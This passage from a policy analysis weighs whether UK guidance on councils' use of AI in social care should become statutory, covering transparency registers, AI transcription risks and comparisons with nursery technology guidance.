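Councils do not seem to have a general duty to publish a list of their AI tools. The government has a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which public bodies describe their tools and what they use them for. It is compulsory for central government departments but voluntary for councils. Eichler reported in February that the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked the government to require transparency reporting, a request that would make little sense if councils already had to do it.

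The government favours openness in principle. Its *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, which is also advisory, calls transparency "foundational to all other ethical principles" because it lets people scrutinise what public bodies do.

A determined person can find out quite a lot about a council's use of AI. Councils must publish details of contracts worth more than £5,000, so a search for the supplier Beam will often turn up a licence for Magic Notes. The search won't show which teams use the tool or whether they use it in child protection, and it may miss an AI feature that came with software the council already had. Privacy notices fill some of the gaps, and anyone can send a freedom of information request. But a parent who has a week to answer a social worker's report can't wait a month for a reply, and may not know to ask whether AI was used.

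### Should the guidance be binding?

One argument for stronger rules is that a family's protection depends on where they live, because councils differ on whether staff may use AI transcription in statutory work and on how long they keep recordings. Non-statutory guidance may also have the least effect on the councils that most need it, since a council that takes little care over its tools is less likely to read advice about them.

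The government can't easily tell where that is happening. DfE admitted in *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* that it had limited information about how councils were using AI, and councils don't have to provide it. If they had to register their tools and report serious errors, ministers would at least know where there was cause for concern.

People who use social care also have little power to protect themselves. A mother under investigation, for example, can't choose another council. Nine days before publishing the guidance, MacAlister (2026) told a conference of council leaders that social care "can disempower families". The minister was not talking about AI, but disempowered families may be unable to correct a false statement in an official record.

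However, the technology changes quickly, and detailed rules could soon be out of date. techUK distinguishes between separate AI tools and AI that suppliers build into case management systems, and a law about buying AI tools might miss a built-in feature that arrives in a routine update. techUK also describes the use of AI in children's social care as early and exploratory. Nobody has measured which checks work, so the government could easily require one that takes up staff time and catches few errors.

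Councils also differ in how widely they use AI. Lancashire has given it to thousands of staff, while Kingston started its pilot with three. A rule that suits one could be wasteful for the other. Advice is also easier to revise than a rule as problems come up, and adults' services can already report them. SCIE, the charity that published Lacey's report, holds quarterly sessions where councils can raise new risks, which a partner organisation then passes to DHSC.

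Speed is a good reason to keep technical details out of an Act, but a weaker reason to avoid statutory guidance. Under the *Rixon* test, a council could depart from an outdated instruction if it had a good reason. Ministers can also revise statutory guidance, as they have repeatedly done with *Working together*. Statutory guidance would take longer to issue, because the Care Act requires ministers to consult before issuing it under section 78. The consultation might be an advantage, since families and people who use services could comment on the guidance.

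Not all the organisations that complain about unclear rules want binding ones. Care England, for example, asked mainly for training and more supportive regulators. According to Lepone, Care England also asked in its report for the Casey Commission, which is reviewing the future of adult social care, to consider the role of AI. The commission could consider binding rules for adults' services, but not for children's.

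DfE has been willing to go further on other subjects. It is drafting the first statutory guidance on a new legal duty to share information that could protect a child, building on earlier non-statutory advice, according to the Department for Education's *Statutory guidance for information sharing duty*. Organisations will have to comply except in exceptional circumstances. Inspectors may also take compliance into account, according to the department's *Information sharing duty draft statutory guidance for safeguarding organisations and their practitioners*. By contrast, nobody has told inspectors what to do with the November guidance on AI.

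A closer comparison is the guidance on technology in nurseries and other early years settings, which the government published in December 2026, within weeks of the social care guidance. It includes an instruction never to upload identifiable photographs of children to AI tools. The government plans to consult next year on making the early years guidance statutory, according to the Department for Education's *New CCTV pilot and guidance to keep children safe in nurseries*. The NSPCC, a children's charity, wants it to become law.

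The November guidance followed serious cases of abuse in nurseries, which explain much of the urgency. But the expert review behind it also found that a lack of clear guidance had led to inconsistent practice, one of the problems the new guidance is meant to solve. The departments have not announced a similar consultation for social care.

The government treated some nursery technology differently from the rest. The review found too little evidence to require cameras in every nursery, so the government is paying for a pilot in up to 90 settings, with findings due by 2028. It could make the same distinction in social care. It could now require councils to disclose which tools they use and to test them with people who have different accents and disabilities, since neither requirement needs a trial first. It has much less evidence on how long a social worker should spend checking a draft, and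 would do better to test that before making a rule.
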